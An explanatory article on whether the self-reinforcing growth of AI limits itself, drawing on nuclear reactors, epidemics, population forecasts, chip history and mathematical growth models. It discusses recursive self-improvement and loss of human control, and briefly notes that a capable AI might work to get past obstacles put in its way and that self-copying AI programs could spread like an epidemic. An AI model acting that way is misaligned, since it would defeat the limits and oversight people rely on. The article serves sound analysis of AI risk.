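# Exponential growth in AI and catastrophic risk: whether the spread of AI limits itself

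## What it means to say that AI growth feeds on itself

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now earn money that buys more computing power, and they do a growing part of the work of building their successors. Many researchers and AI companies therefore describe progress in AI as a feedback process, in which each advance helps produce the next. Some argue that this process could bring AI to a dangerous level before anything stops it. In this debate, catastrophe usually means mass death or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. Sceptics mostly accept that some feedback exists but doubt its strength, and they expect cost, friction and shortages to slow it, as they slowed earlier technologies.

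### Origin of the idea

The mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion", and that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". In the passages quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, Good held that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and thought it more likely than not that one would exist within the twentieth century. He therefore did not mean the paper mainly as a warning. No such machine was built by then, but his reasoning does not depend on the date.

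The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned the passage into a chain of premises in *The Singularity*. He argued that people will build human-level AI, that this will lead to AI above human level, and that AI far above human level will follow. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", his term for whatever keeps an intelligent system from using a capacity it has, such as a war or a decision to stop.

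Much of the later discussion goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", as Salvaggio notes in the sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared the idea to investing in bonds. An investor who spends the interest receives the same sum every year, while one who uses it to buy more bonds gets compound growth. An AI system that rewrites its own methods is like the second investor. Yudkowsky expected such a process either to fade out or to accelerate sharply, because a moderate pace would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. A reader objected in the comments that the growth rate in the bond equation can take any value, so the equation doesn't separate slow growth from fast. Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion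 Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the matter as an open question about investment, asking how much further ability a system gains when it uses its ability to improve itself.

### The argument in premises

Neither Good's passage nor Chalmers's version mentions danger in its premises. The argument that links growth to catastrophe needs more steps:

1. **AI growth compounds.** Each increase in AI supplies some of the means for the next. Measurements of computing power, money, ability and adoption bear on this premise, and so do controlled tests of AI systems doing AI research.
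2. **No internal limit stops the growth below a dangerous level.** The relevant evidence comes from other feedback systems, from mathematical models, and from attempts to locate the thresholds for runaway growth.
3. **People and institutions respond more slowly than AI grows.** Here the evidence is the speed at which AI reaches new users and developers, and the record of how people dealt with harm once it appeared.
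4. **So the risk of catastrophe rises as AI grows.** Records of incidents can show whether harm has in fact risen with growth so far.

A person can accept the premise about limits without believing in endless growth, because the premise concerns where the limit lies. Chalmers grants that the laws of physics rule out unlimited increases in intelligence, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical maximum. If he is right, AI could far surpass human intelligence before reaching that maximum, so the limit would offer no protection.

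*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the Oxford research institute Forethought, offers a typical defence of the premise about slow institutions. Forethought expects that rapid progress would by default leave no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. In *When AI builds itself*, the AI company Anthropic makes the related point that past arms-control regimes took decades to build and that AI developers do not have that long. Both are predictions about the pace of future progress, so they are only as reliable as the growth forecasts behind them.

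The "so" in the last line also depends on an unstated assumption that more AI brings more danger. Yudkowsky explicitly declines to treat a very fast takeoff as bad in itself, and says the outcome would depend on the system's goals. AI could also strengthen defences against the harms it makes possible. Someone could therefore accept all the premises about growth and still reject the conclusion.

### Growth in numbers

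Suppose a company owns 1,000 AI chips. Over six months, each chip earns enough to buy an average of 1.2 new chips, and then wears out. The *generation time*, which is how long one round of feedback takes, is six months. The *multiplication factor*, which is the number of new units each unit produces in one round, is 1.2. The company has 1,200 chips after one round, 1,440 after two and 1,728 after three.

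This is *exponential growth*, which means that the stock grows at a rate proportional to its current size. The *doubling time* therefore stays constant, at just under four rounds, or about 23 months. Going from 10,000 chips to 20,000 takes as long as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If the multiplication factor stayed the same but each round took three months instead of six, the stock would double in about eleven and a half months. With a factor of 0.9, the stock would shrink towards nothing, however short the rounds were.

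Now suppose the site has electricity for only 10,000 chips. As it fills up, power becomes more expensive and each chip earns less. Suppose the growth factor falls in a straight line, from 1.2 when the site is almost empty to 1.1 at 5,000 chips and 1 at 10,000. The number of chips then follows a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that starts out like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling.

| Time | Factor stays at 1.2 | Factor falls as the site fills | Factor stays at 0.9 |
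|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 years | 2,074 | 1,900 | 656 |
| 5 years | 6,192 | 4,262 | 349 |
| 10 years | 38,338 | 8,543 | 122 |

After two years, the company with a ceiling is only 8% behind the company without one, so an outsider with slightly noisy data on a company's chips could not tell whether it had a ceiling. After ten years, the difference is more than fourfold. Even a long record of steady doubling is therefore weak evidence about where the doubling will end.

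If the chips also helped to design better chips, the multiplication factor might rise from round to round, which would keep shortening the doubling time. This is called super-exponential growth. Journalists often use "exponential" for all of these kinds of growth. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* defines it as a number that keeps going up faster, which also describes super-exponential growth and the first half of a logistic curve.

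Yudkowsky borrowed the multiplication factor from the physics of the first nuclear reactor, though he said he was not arguing by analogy, and used it to classify views about AI. People who put the factor below one expect a "fizzle", because each round of self-improvement yields less than the last. A factor slightly above one produces "combustion", in which the whole economy gradually speeds up. An "explosion" requires a factor well above one and rounds short enough that the system can reinvest its gains without waiting for new chip factories.

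### What it is that grows

The chip count in the example is a single number, but "AI growth" can refer to growth in at least three things. The first is ability, or what the best systems can do. The second is the amount of compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI) and use (how many copies run and how much work people give them). The third is the number of actors, such as companies, governments and individuals, who have the technology.

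Ability is the hardest to measure. Chalmers points out that Good's argument assumes intelligence can be measured and compared between systems. Copies are easier to count. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a case in which three years of software progress happen in one. Software has lately become about three times more efficient each year, so 10 million "digital workers" would become about 270 million on the same chips. The workers would also become more able, which the figure of 270 million does not include.

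The number of actors can fall as AI ability rises. If one company's systems began to improve themselves very quickly, that company could pull far ahead, and Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that power could then become concentrated in one country or firm. Older models can also reach thousands of new developers while the best systems do not improve. The two trends create different dangers, because greater ability changes what the worst accident or attack could be, and more actors means more people who could cause one.

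### Three loops

In the *investment loop*, compute lets researchers train better models, better models make better products, products attract users, users bring revenue, and revenue pays for more compute. OpenAI's finance chief describes this loop in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's compute rose from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts, and its annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. According to 80,000 Hours, doubling the number of chips could more than double revenue, because twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of a model and also train a better one.

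OpenAI's two figures would rise together if the loop were working, but also if investors paid for the chips and customers happened to follow. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) lists private capital and commercial partnerships alongside product revenue as sources of funds. Part of the loop therefore depends on expected revenue, and investors can change their expectations much faster than anyone can build a data centre.

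In the *research loop*, or recursive self-improvement, AI helps develop better AI. AI systems write code and run experiments, some experiments lead to better methods, developers use those methods to train a new model, and the new model does more of the research. Anthropic describes the end point of this process as a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and says no such system exists yet.

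One form of progress is what Anthropic calls a compute multiplier. Willison (2026), a programmer who transcribed the company's video for investors, quotes the example of a fourfold multiplier, which reduces the compute needed for the same training from 100 units to 25. Multipliers stack, so a second fourfold multiplier would reduce it to about six. Anthropic expects its model Claude to find such multipliers by itself and at a growing rate, though a company is likely to be optimistic in a video for investors.

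In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field, Wen (2026) reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for gains that make a system better at producing further gains. A system can keep improving something without being in this loop. Wen finds that some systems achieve it in limited settings, but that existing studies do not establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates. The usual measure of the loop's strength is the *returns to software research*, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles for each doubling of research effort. If AI does all the research, a value above one means that each doubling comes sooner than the last, while a value below one means that progress continues but slows down.

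Generation times vary widely. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months. AI systems could also design better chips, but factories would need many months to adopt the designs and make enough chips. If robots built the factories, each round would take years. These delays are one reason few people now expect an overnight explosion.

The *spread loop* works through price and copying. When AI becomes cheaper, more tasks become worth automating and more people use it, and the extra revenue and experience help developers cut costs again. OpenAI cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% in July 2026. It also reports that a stronger model helped its engineers reduce the cost of serving its models by 20%. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters. Some people then publish smaller or cheaper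 versions, which attract more developers. Others copy a stronger model by training their own on its answers.

One loop can weaken another. Cheap copies and price wars bring in users, but they can reduce the revenue that the investment loop depends on.

### What could stop the growth

Some limits on AI growth are physical, because AI needs chips, factories and electricity, and the supply of each is limited at any time. The ultimate ceiling may be very far off. Forethought very roughly estimates that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before reaching physical limits, and that better chip technology could add a factor of about a million. Nearer shortages may matter more. Anthropic names chip fabrication and power grid expansion as possible constraints. It concedes that today's exponential trends may turn out to be S-curves, but thinks a stall unlikely.

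Growth can also hit economic limits, when the next gain costs more than it is worth or nobody will pay for it. 80,000 Hours describes a point at which everyone already has a hundred PhDs checking every tiny decision and one more chip no longer earns back its cost. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, argues that the research loop must be closed, self-amplifying and free of efficiency losses, and that friction undermines all three conditions. Adding agents and compute then produces more and more repetition, and Lambert expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, also implies a limit. If AI did nine tenths of the work on a new model instantly, the remaining tenth would still cap the speed-up at tenfold. Anthropic has already seen a mild case, in which human review of code became the bottleneck once AI wrote code faster. That limit would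 lift if AI could also do the review.

The remaining limits are deliberate, and consist of laws, agreements and restraint by developers. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Restraint can also be short-lived. In June 2026 Anthropic announced hidden safeguards that would make its model Claude Fable 5 less useful to people developing frontier models. Willison records that it withdrew the policy after an outcry from researchers.

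Growth is self-limiting in the strict sense when the growth itself creates the forces that stop it, and only physical and economic limits work this way. More chips draw more power and make the next chip more expensive to run. More research uses up the easy discoveries. In the worked example, the multiplication factor fell because the site filled up, and nobody had to notice or decide anything. A law limiting the company to 3,000 chips might produce a similar curve, but only if legislators passed it in time and nobody found a way around it. Yudkowsky adds that a capable AI system might work to get past an obstacle, whereas a pile of uranium does not push its control rods back out.

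AI growth can itself lead to laws that limit it, because growth alarms people and alarmed people pass laws. But this depends on human judgement, and anyone who accepts the premise about slow institutions doubts that people will judge and act quickly enough. Counting law as an internal limit would settle that question by definition.

It is not always clear whether growth has limited itself. A power shortage may come from a lack of turbines or from officials who refuse permits, and often from both. A financial crash counts as self-limiting if disappointing revenue from overbuilt data centres sets it off. A crash set off by a war or a pandemic, which Axios lists among the possible triggers, would also stop growth, but for reasons unrelated to the growth itself.

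## Reactors, epidemics, populations and chips: how other feedback systems grew

AI is still growing, so nobody can yet see whether its growth will limit itself. Chain reactions in nuclear reactors, epidemics, human populations and computer chips have also grown through feedback, and people have measured each closely enough to say what slowed its growth or kept it going.

### Chicago Pile-1

Yudkowsky borrowed the multiplication factor from Chicago Pile-1, a reactor that first ran on 2 December 1942. A team under the physicist Enrico Fermi had built it by stacking graphite blocks and lumps of uranium in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other uranium atoms. The graphite slows the neutrons, which makes further splits more likely. Cadmium absorbs neutrons, so the team could hold the reaction back by pushing cadmium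 strips into the pile and let it grow by pulling them out.

With a factor below one, the reaction in such a pile levels off without intervention. A few uranium atoms split spontaneously, and each neutron they release starts a chain that dies out. At a factor of 0.99, one starting neutron leads to 100 neutrons in total, and at 0.999 it leads to 1,000. At a factor of one or more, the total has no upper limit.

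According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), a history that draws on eyewitness accounts, the neutron count rose and then levelled off where Fermi had predicted each time the physicist George Weil pulled the last control rod out a little further. In mid-afternoon Fermi asked Weil to pull it out another foot and told the head of the project, Arthur Compton, that this time the count would keep climbing.

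Fermi (1952) reported in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* that with all the cadmium out, the factor was about 1.0006, so every 10,000 neutrons led to about 10,006 in the next round. The best-known account in the AI debate is *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In their telling, the radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes. Those fourteen doublings would multiply it by about 16,000.

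The original records are less consistent. Fermi says in one passage that the neutron count doubled about every minute with the cadmium fully out, and in another he gives a "relaxation time" of about two minutes. The eyewitness history gives 28 minutes, but one of its footnotes changes the start from 3:25 to 3:36, which leaves 17 minutes before the shutdown at 3:53. Depending on which figures one combines, the count rose by a factor of anywhere from a few hundred to many millions. The figure of 16,000 is therefore a fair illustration but not a measurement.

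The run ended at about half a watt, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official report on the American bomb project. Even after this growth, the pile produced less power than a torch bulb. Ten days later the team raised it to about 200 watts, fewer than nine doublings from half a watt, and stopped because more radiation would have endangered people in and around the building. An observer can therefore learn little about danger from the growth rate alone, because danger also depends on the starting level and on how much of the growing quantity it takes to do harm.

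### Delayed neutrons and the narrow margin

The chain reaction in the pile took minutes to double because a few of its neutrons arrived late. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, appear the moment an atom splits. The rest, called delayed neutrons, come later from fragments of the split atom. For uranium-235, the type of uranium that splits most readily, delayed neutrons make up 0.65% of the total, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's handbook chapter *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons* (1993). Their average delay is 12.5 seconds, according to another page of the handbook.

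The few delayed neutrons account for most of the average neutron lifetime. *Supplement to Chapter 8 of Reactor Theory Fundamentals* (2004) multiplies the share of neutrons that are delayed, 0.7%, by a delay of 13 seconds and gets an average lifetime of 0.091 seconds, which serves as the generation time. If the number of neutrons grows by a factor of 1.0006 each round, it doubles in about 1,155 rounds. At 0.091 seconds per round, that takes 105 seconds, close to the two minutes in the story.

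If the factor stayed the same but each round took a thousandth of a second, the pile would double every 1.2 seconds. The 16,000-fold rise would take 16 seconds instead of nearly half an hour, and another 16 seconds would multiply it by 16,000 again. A person operating a control rod can manage the slower rise but would have almost no chance of stopping the faster one.

The reaction in Fermi's pile grew slowly because the multiplication factor exceeded one by much less than the share of neutrons that were delayed. Every 10,000 neutrons produced 10,006 in the next round, of which about 65 arrived late. The other 9,941, the prompt neutrons, were fewer than the 10,000 that produced them, so the reaction could grow only once the late ones arrived. When the factor exceeds one by more than about 0.65%, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction alone. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency,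 gives the same explanation with a margin of 0.7%, of which Fermi used about a tenth.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another supplement to the book, calls this kind of change a threshold effect. Adding a little more uranium moves the factor smoothly from just below one to just above it, and the pile as a whole then behaves completely differently, even though the individual neutrons don't change. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI could cross a similar threshold, for instance when AI systems become able to build better AI systems.

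They also credit Fermi's understanding of the physics for the safety of the pile, which had no containment building and stood in the middle of a city. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, Fermi had persuaded Compton that his calculations were reliable enough to rule out a runaway reaction. But the team also took precautions. One man stood ready with an axe to cut a rope and drop a safety rod into the pile, and three others waited above it with a cadmium solution. By Fermi's own account, an automatic safety device ended the first run. These precautions made sense because the physics gave people time to use them.

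### "Every process hits a limit"

People often respond to fears of runaway growth by arguing that no feedback process goes on forever. *Wrangling with Explosive AI Growth*, a recent article in the Harvard Kennedy School's Student Policy Review, argues that scarce resources and diminishing returns turned industrial growth into an S-curve, and that limited human attention is now doing the same to the growth of information. On this view, shortages of power, chips and data will eventually slow AI as well.

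Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a dialogue between Salviati and Simplicio, two names from Galileo. Simplicio says that stacking uranium must be safe because the reaction will reach some limit. Salviati replies that "just because there's a limit somewhere doesn't mean the limit is low," and gives the example of a bullet, which has a maximum speed but still goes through skin.

Chalmers made the same point about physical limits on intelligence, and the logic is sound. The student article's own history supports Salviati, since in its account energy use grew tenfold between 1750 and 1900. Industrial growth may have followed an S-curve, but it had changed the world by the time it slowed. Logic alone can't show how high the limit for AI is, so someone who accepts Salviati's reply may still think the limit is low.

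In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, the software engineer Steve Newman supports the argument from limits by observing that the Earth still exists in its current form, so no feedback process in billions of years has spiralled completely out of control. He accepts that AI might be the first. The planet's survival is a weak test, because a process could kill most people and leave the planet in place. The record is also biased, because nobody would be here to record a process that had destroyed everyone.

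A limit can also arrive too late to serve as a warning. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine bacteria that double every hour in a laboratory dish. The colony takes a day or two to become visible, then covers the whole dish within hours. The edge of the dish stops the bacteria, but anyone who waited to see them has very little time left to act. They add that their case for catastrophe doesn't depend on growth this abrupt, only on AI continuing to improve, at whatever speed, until it surpasses people. Thresholds matter to them mainly as a reason to act early.

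### Where the reactor comparison breaks down

The comparison between AI and a nuclear pile concerns how a single pile goes from almost inert to highly reactive as it passes a critical size. People sometimes confuse this with the jump in explosive power that came with the atomic bomb. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best one was thousands of times more potent. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, explains that this jump came from replacing chemical energy with nuclear energy, and that AI has no obvious equivalent. Grace therefore warns against treating the sudden arrival of nuclear weapons as evidence that AI will arrive just as suddenly.

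The pile also differs from AI in having two separate quantities, the fuel and the neutrons. The arrangement of the fuel sets the multiplication factor, which determines whether the number of neutrons grows or shrinks. Doubling the neutrons does not change the factor, at least at low power. The simplest models of self-improving AI have only one quantity, ability, which both grows and determines how fast it grows. Fire may be a better comparison, because a fire's heat determines whether it keeps burning. Fermi compared the pile to a rubbish heap that spontaneously catches fire.

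This objection has more force against the research loop than against the investment loop. In the investment loop, a company's existing technology and prices decide how much each chip earns, and the number of chips grows on that basis, much as neutrons do in a given pile. In the research loop, the output changes the growth factor. That makes AI harder to predict than the pile but no safer, because the factor could rise or fall. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that an unknown effect had raised the pile's factor from 1.0006 to 1.02 as the neutrons multiplied, which would have left people no time to react. They cite a real surprise of this type from 1954, when the Castle Bravo bomb exploded with three times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react.

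The other major difference is how much Fermi knew. As his team built the pile, they measured its neutrons daily and calculated a number that would fall to zero at the critical size. The number was 390 after the 15th layer, 149 after the 36th and 9.5 after the 54th, which suggested that the pile would reach critical size at about the 56th. The team stopped at the 57th. The measurements mattered as much as the theory. Smyth records that the pile reached critical size at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimate required, because earlier experiments had made the materials look less reactive than they were.

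Nobody has a countdown like this for AI. Not knowing where a threshold lies is a reason for caution if there is evidence that it exists and that crossing it would do harm. Without further evidence, scientists' disagreement about the threshold supports neither Simplicio, who takes comfort from it, nor Salviati, who finds it more worrying because it means they don't know what they are doing. Fermi had evidence for caution, because his smaller piles already multiplied neutrons. For AI, the evidence would have to come from measurements of how much AI systems speed up the work of improving AI.

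### Loops that fade out

Many feedback loops are real but weak. Newman gives the example of a manufacturer that spends its profits on research to increase them. If the firm spends $10 million a year on making its product, and then pays $5 million for research that makes the process 3% more efficient, it saves $300,000 a year and needs more than 16 years to recover the cost. Research raises profit, which pays for more research, but each dollar spent brings back too little to start runaway growth.

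Newman describes several real feedback loops that have not run out of control. Teachers train the next generation of teachers, and better chips run the software that engineers use to design chips. In evolution, a successful species has more members and therefore more chances of useful mutations, which should make it more successful still. Newman attributes the lack of runaway growth to limits outside each loop, such as human intelligence in teaching and the manufacturing process in chips.

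Some of these examples carry over to AI better than others. A school can't copy its best teacher, and a new teacher takes more than twenty years to grow up and train, whereas an AI company can run thousands of copies of its best model as soon as training ends. Chip design is the closer match, because it involves research on a technology that helps with its own development. But chips improved exponentially for decades rather than fading out, although their growth rate did not rise.

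Newman's essay dates from the time of GPT-4, when AI could do little more than routine coding in AI research. Its picture of AI's abilities is out of date, but its argument about returns still applies because it concerns what happens after AI can do the research. Newman expected AI at about the level of human experts either to double the pace of progress for some years or to sustain the existing pace as discoveries became harder. He thought stronger systems could produce an upward spiral, but considered this unlikely in the near to medium term.

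### Epidemics

An epidemic has a multiplication factor too. Epidemiologists call it the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. They also measure the generation time, a term that Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies to AI.

The reproduction number falls as the disease spreads, because people who have recovered are usually immune for a while. If each case would infect two others in a population with no immunity, it will infect only one when half the population is immune. More generally, if the starting number is R, new cases begin to fall once a share of 1 − 1/R of the population is immune, which is two thirds for R = 3.

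The table shows an imaginary disease with a starting number of two spreading through a city of a million people, beginning with 1,000 cases. It assumes that people mix at random, do not change their behaviour and catch the disease only once.

| Round | New cases | New cases per case in the round before | Share of people infected so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7,900 | 1.98 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 53,600 | 1.83 | 11% |
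| 9 | 153,800 | 1.17 | 49% |
| 12 | 46,900 | 0.53 | 76% |
| 15 | 3,800 | 0.41 | 79% |

For the first few rounds, the epidemic looks like plain doubling. It peaks in the ninth round, when about half the city has had the disease, and then shrinks without anyone deciding to stop it. This is the clearest example of a self-limiting process, because each infection leaves one fewer person to infect later. But so many people are infectious at the peak that roughly another 300,000 catch the disease during the decline, which brings the total to about 80% of the city. If the disease killed one patient in a hundred, about 8,000 people would die before it stopped by itself, so here too the limit comes only after serious harm.

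Caution can bring the number down much earlier. If residents halved their contacts after the sixth round, each case would infect about 0.9 others, and the epidemic would start to shrink with only 11% of the city infected. If they then went back to normal, the number would return to almost 1.8, because most people would still have no immunity. In many countries during the COVID-19 pandemic, infections fell under restrictions and rose again after governments lifted them.

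Of the three AI loops, the spread loop is most like an epidemic. Each new user leaves one fewer person who has yet to start using AI, so the number of users must eventually level off. But users don't gain anything like immunity. They can run more copies or switch to a stronger system when one comes out, so running out of new users doesn't limit the amount of AI work or the ability of the systems. AI programs that copied themselves between computers would be more like an epidemic, with security fixes acting as immunity.

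### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois calculated in *Science* that world population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, which produces a logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues thought people might be different, because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population could improve its living conditions and grow faster. In their equation, the percentage growth rate rises almost in proportion to the population, so doubling the population nearly doubles the rate. The solution is a hyperbola, in which world population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until the final date, when the formula gives an infinite population. Each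 doubling takes about half of the remaining time, so a doubling that took 34 years would be followed by one of about 17 years and then one of about eight.

The fit to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, was very close, with a typical error of about 7%. The team put the uncertainty in the date at five and a half years either way. They reckoned that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years from the data of his own time.

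For decades afterwards the forecast seemed to hold. Umpleby's 1987 paper in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, according to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*. The article *End of the world in 2026?* dates the break from the forecast to around 2000. The table compares the 1960 curve with rounded population figures.

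| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Yearly growth on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% |

When the date arrived last month, the world had a little over eight billion people.

The runaway ended long before the totals showed it. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and then declined, while the curve required a rate that kept rising and reached 2% only in 1977. Because actual growth in the 1960s was faster than the curve required, population stayed ahead of the curve for about thirty years after the growth rate peaked, and anyone looking only at the totals would have thought the runaway was continuing. Someone could make the same mistake with AI by checking whether the latest figure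 lies on a trend line but not whether the growth rate is still rising.

The cause of the slowdown also surprised both sides. Population growth slowed because birth rates fell as more children survived, more women went to school and contraception spread. *End of the world in 2026?* faults the model for ignoring finite resources, but food supplies and incomes per person were rising while birth rates fell. Von Foerster and colleagues had written that holding population steady would mean cutting families to just over two children, which they expected to be extraordinarily difficult. The world average is now close to that number, mostly because couples chose smaller families. Adding a resource ceiling to the 1960 curve would have correctly predicted a slowdown, but for the wrong reason.

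Scott Alexander's essay *1960* (2019) describes a feedback loop in which more people produced more technology, which supported more people. The loop broke when population growth slowed, as rich societies chose not to turn their wealth into more children. Alexander suggests that AI could restart it by turning money into researchers. A company can buy chips and run AI researchers on them without waiting for children to grow up. Investors can also choose to stop, but they face competitive pressure to continue that parents did not.

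### Moore's law and the supply of researchers

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It held for decades, but only because companies put more and more people to work on it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This means that research productivity, the growth each researcher produces, has fallen. They also found falling productivity in every other area they examined.

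An earlier version of the study put the decline in research productivity for chips at about 6.8% a year, as The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported. At that rate, productivity halves about every ten years, so the industry has to double its research effort each decade to keep the same pace. Better chips and design software helped the engineers, but not nearly enough to make the extra engineers unnecessary. The growth was exponential because people kept supplying more research from outside the feedback loop.

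This supports scepticism about self-improving AI. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that predictions of very rapid self-improvement rest on growth assumptions with too little support. If discoveries in AI become harder at a similar rate, each new system will face a harder problem than the last one.

However, chip density grew much faster than research effort. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while density doubled about twenty times in roughly forty years. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with nearly five doublings of density. The returns to software research are measured by the same ratio for AI software, and progress there can speed up if the ratio is above one. If every doubling in chip density had also doubled the amount of chip research, progress would have sped up even though ideas were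 getting harder to find.

That did not happen, because a chip with twice as many transistors does not do the work of twice as many engineers. AI systems might, since their developers train them to do research, among other things. But the ratio may not be as high for AI software, and research also needs experiments, which use computing power. The history of chips therefore shows that falling research productivity is compatible with a runaway, but not that AI software has high enough returns to produce one.

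### What comparison can and cannot show

Comparisons with other systems are useful for disproving general rules. Much of the public argument about AI assumes either that all feedback explodes or that a self-limiting process slows down before it causes serious harm. Teaching is a counterexample to the first rule, and epidemics are a counterexample to the second.

These comparisons are poor at predicting a particular case, partly because people choose which comparison to make. Someone who starts from Chicago Pile-1 will look for a threshold, while someone who starts from a manufacturer with a research budget will look for diminishing returns. Counting cases on each side doesn't help, because there is no natural list to count from, and weak feedback loops are common but mostly too dull for anyone to record.

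In each of the earlier cases, growth also depended on something outside the growing quantity, whether that was the fuel, the supply of people without immunity, the wishes of parents or the number of engineers. AI may differ from neutrons, which cannot redesign a reactor, and from chips, which cannot run a chip company. People who expect a runaway think AI will take over the work that its own growth depends on. If it does, we can learn little from these precedents about how fast it would grow. If it takes over only some of that work, the rest may hold back its growth, as the supply of engineers held back chips. Only measurements of AI itself can show how much of the work would remain.

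## Mathematical models of AI that improves AI

If AI takes over the work of improving AI, better AI supplies more research labour, which speeds up progress, but discoveries also become harder to find, which slows it down. Economists and AI researchers have modelled both effects mathematically to work out how strong the feedback must be before progress accelerates by itself.

### Three shapes of growth

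The simplest model has one quantity, A, which stands for the ability or efficiency of AI systems. Its speed of growth depends on its own size:

dA/dt = k × A^p

The left side is the rate at which A increases. On the right, k is a constant that scales that rate, and the exponent p determines the shape of the curve.

When p is one, doubling A doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate stays constant and A grows exponentially. When p is below one, doubling A less than doubles the speed, so A still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When p is above one, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. The 1960 population forecast used an equation of this type, with p almost two.

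In the table, A starts at one and k is 0.1 per year, so all three curves initially grow at about 10% a year.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last. For p = 1.5 this factor is 0.71, so the doublings take 5.9 years, 4.1, 2.9, 2.1 and so on. Their total approaches 20 years but never exceeds it, so the curve reaches infinity in year 20.

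A logistic curve comes from subtracting a term that starts small and grows faster than A itself:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling, 10,000 chips in the example of the company with limited electricity. When A reaches K, the subtracted term cancels all the growth. A similar term can flatten a curve that would otherwise reach infinity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI system to become infinitely capable. Researchers use equations that reach infinity because they might fit a long period of growth before other factors become more important.

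### AI in Jones's growth model

The simple equation leaves open what p would be for AI. Most recent work derives it from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for the productivity of researchers.

The power λ (lambda) describes crowding. It is at most one because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.74 times as fast.

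The power β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls by 29% each time technology (A) doubles. With a fixed number of researchers, the power on A is 1 − β, which is below one, so the percentage growth rate must keep falling. Jones attributed long-run exponential growth to population growth, which kept supplying more researchers.

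AI could supply them instead. Let C be the amount of compute and let A be software efficiency, meaning how much research labour each unit of compute provides. If AI does all the research, then L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, only the last term changes, so the equation reduces to the simple one with p = 1 + λ − β. The outcome then depends only on crowding (λ) and on how quickly ideas get harder to find (β). If λ is 0.8, progress accelerates when β is 0.5 (p = 1.3) and slows when β is 1.2 (p = 0.6).

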